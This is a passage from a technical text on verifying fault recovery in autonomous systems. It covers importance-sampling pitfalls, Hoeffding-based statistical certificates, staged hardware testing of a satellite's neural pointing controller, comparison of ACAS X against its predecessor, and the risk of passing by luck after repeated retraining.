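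A set of 1,000 tests has about a 1 percent chance of including a failure in that phase. In the other 99 percent of sets, the estimate stays near 0.04 percent and its standard error looks small. If such a failure does occur, its weight is 0.02 / 0.0001 = 200, and the estimate jumps to about 20 percent. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but each individual result is far off.

A common check is whether the weights of all the tests average about 1. This check wouldn't reveal the problem, because even without any tests from the full-speed phase, the weights average about 0.98, well within the normal variation for 1,000 tests.

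A safer approach is to draw at least half the tests from the real distribution, which keeps every weight at 2 or less. In 10,000 tests, at least about 100 faults would then begin at full speed, and recovery would fail in roughly ten of those tests. Engineers still need to know the real distribution. If they think only 0.2 percent of faults begin at full speed, they will underestimate that part of the risk tenfold, however many tests they run.

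### From test results to a certificate

The statistical certificate described earlier is meant to show that a network meets a failure limit set by a public authority. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the tests. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that the measured average is too low by at least t is at most

e^(−2 n t²)

If the tests show no failures, certifying a failure rate below δ with an error probability of α therefore takes

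n = ln(1/α) / (2 δ²)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 1.5 million tests, while the direct calculation gave 3,000. The number is so much larger because the inequality doesn't account for how little the results vary when failures are rare.

The difference grows as the limit gets stricter. Levy and Perl suggest using the inequality to plan tests for a failure probability of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence. That would take 2.3 billion billion samples, or about 73,000 years at a million samples a second. If each sample counts as a pass or a fail, the direct calculation needs 4.6 billion samples. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers to reject networks that are safe enough.

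They illustrate the procedure with a camera system for automatic emergency braking, but report no measured failure rate. The example sets a limit of one failure in a billion hours, then compares it with the probability that a small change to an image makes the network misread it. The two aren't directly comparable, because the limit is a rate per hour and the probability applies to a single image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour, and misreading one of them wouldn't necessarily prevent the car from braking. Designers would have to work out how misread images lead to failed stops before they could compare the two.

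One idea in the proposal is useful for recovery even without the certificate. Levy and Perl divide the permitted risk among different conditions, such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise:

Σ wᵢ × P(failure in condition i) ≤ δ

where wᵢ is how often the system meets each condition. Engineers could give each kind of fault its own limit in the same way. Suppose jams make up 10 percent of faults and may end in harm 0.4 percent of the time, and all other faults may do so 0.06 percent of the time. The total is 0.094 percent, just under the limit of 0.1 percent. Showing each part with 95 percent confidence takes about 750 jams and 5,000 other faults without a failure. That is nearly twice as many tests as for a single overall limit, but a poor response to jams can't hide behind good results elsewhere.

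Levy and Perl also warn that random samples can miss a small region of inputs where the network fails badly, so an unsafe system could be certified. When testing recovery, engineers can reduce this risk by first using adaptive stress testing to search for failures and fixing those they find. They then need a fresh random sample to estimate the failure rate.

### Repeating the tests on hardware

Simulated results are only as good as the simulator, so engineers have to check it against real hardware. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, do this in stages:

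1. They run many simulations with simple equations, including combinatorial and adaptive stress tests.
2. They repeat some in a more detailed simulation.
3. They run the controller on the spacecraft's own type of processor, connected to the simulator.
4. They add real equipment, such as the control board and the reaction wheels that turn the spacecraft.
5. They use robots or low-friction platforms to imitate the spacecraft's motion.
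6. They test in orbit.

At each stage, the controller's commands affect what it observes next. Replaying recorded data would show only whether the software runs.

The researchers applied this approach to a neural network that sets where a small satellite should point. The network had to keep a sensor aimed in a chosen direction but at least 45 degrees from the Sun. They ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the processor and eight with additional hardware. They skipped the motion stage because the controller used no cameras. The processor tests revealed an error in how the pointing commands were calculated and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

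In orbit, the satellite turned away from its target as the Sun approached and stayed outside the 45-degree limit. Hobbs and colleagues then reran the ground tests from the flight's actual starting conditions. The simulated orientation was usually within 5 degrees of the real one, with the largest differences just after big turns. Those differences are a concern for recovery because a machine often has to make large, sudden movements after a fault.

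They also tested a monitor that predicts when the network will stop meeting its requirements. The performance it predicted for the network began to fall about 350 seconds before the satellite stopped pointing close enough to the target. The satellite was healthy and the problem was a conflict between two goals, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a broken reaction wheel.

Hobbs and colleagues note that hardware tests could include faulty sensors and actuators, but they have not done this yet. The agreement between simulation and flight therefore supports only their model of a healthy satellite, and the model of a damaged one still needs to be checked separately.

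A few hardware tests can't establish a low failure rate. Eight runs without a failure show only that the rate is below 31 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Hardware tests are more useful for checking the simulator. Engineers can test some random faults, some of the worst cases from the search and some faults that begin close to the point where recovery becomes impossible, then compare the real movements with the simulated ones. If the movements differ enough to change the outcome, the engineers have to correct the simulator and repeat the 3,000 simulated tests.

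Safety limits how developers can test aircraft collision avoidance systems in flight. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), they fly only a few scripted encounters, in which the aircraft always stay safely apart. After these tests, ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, underwent a nine-month operational evaluation across the United States.

Engineers can imitate many faults in software and cancel them if a test goes wrong, as they could with the locked joints in CAPABLE's 30 hardware trials. They also need to test with some physical faults, because a software lock doesn't reproduce effects such as an overheating motor.

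### Retesting after a change

For pre-specified recovery, engineers can measure how much of the written procedure their tests cover. The arm's state machine has four modes and four events, so 16 tests cover every rule once. But all 16 would miss the flaw described earlier, which leaves the arm stuck in braking mode if it stops just before the monitor confirms a fault. Testing every sequence of two events from each mode takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tests. One of these reveals the flaw if the engineers also check that the arm eventually starts holding.

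If an engineer changes one rule, the others stay the same, so a reviewer can work out which sequences the change affects. Controllers and diagnosis thresholds need further tests, because a correct transition can still start a movement that the damaged machine can't complete.

A neural network has no comparable list of rules. Engineers can measure how many of its neurons activate during testing, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* cautions that such coverage is a poor measure of the whole system's safety. Tests of learned recovery therefore rely more on faults left out of training and on large samples.

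Retraining can change how the network responds to any fault, including faults it used to handle well. When Liu and colleagues added recovery examples to one model's training data, its average success in the recovery scenes rose from 23.0 to 25.4 percent, but its success on the largest group of ordinary tasks fell from 94.5 to 91.6 percent. Levy and Perl's proposal would require a new certificate after every material update, with the same inputs and limit as before.

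An extension of adaptive stress testing can help find cases where a new version of a system does worse than the old one. It runs both versions side by side with the same random seeds and rewards the adversary when one fails and the other doesn't. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was to replace. In 27,000 of the highest-scoring runs, they found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X. When they reversed the comparison, they found 39 that occurred only with the older system. Engineers could compare a retrained recovery policy with its predecessor in the same way before running the full set of tests.

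Repeated testing makes it easier to pass by luck. A policy that fails in exactly 1 of 1,000 faults has a 5 percent chance of passing the 3,000-fault test. If engineers retrain it 14 times without improving it and test each version on new faults, the chance that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51 percent

To keep the overall chance at 5 percent, they would need to test each version on about 5,600 faults without a failure. They should also record every failed attempt, so that reviewers can see how many versions they tried.
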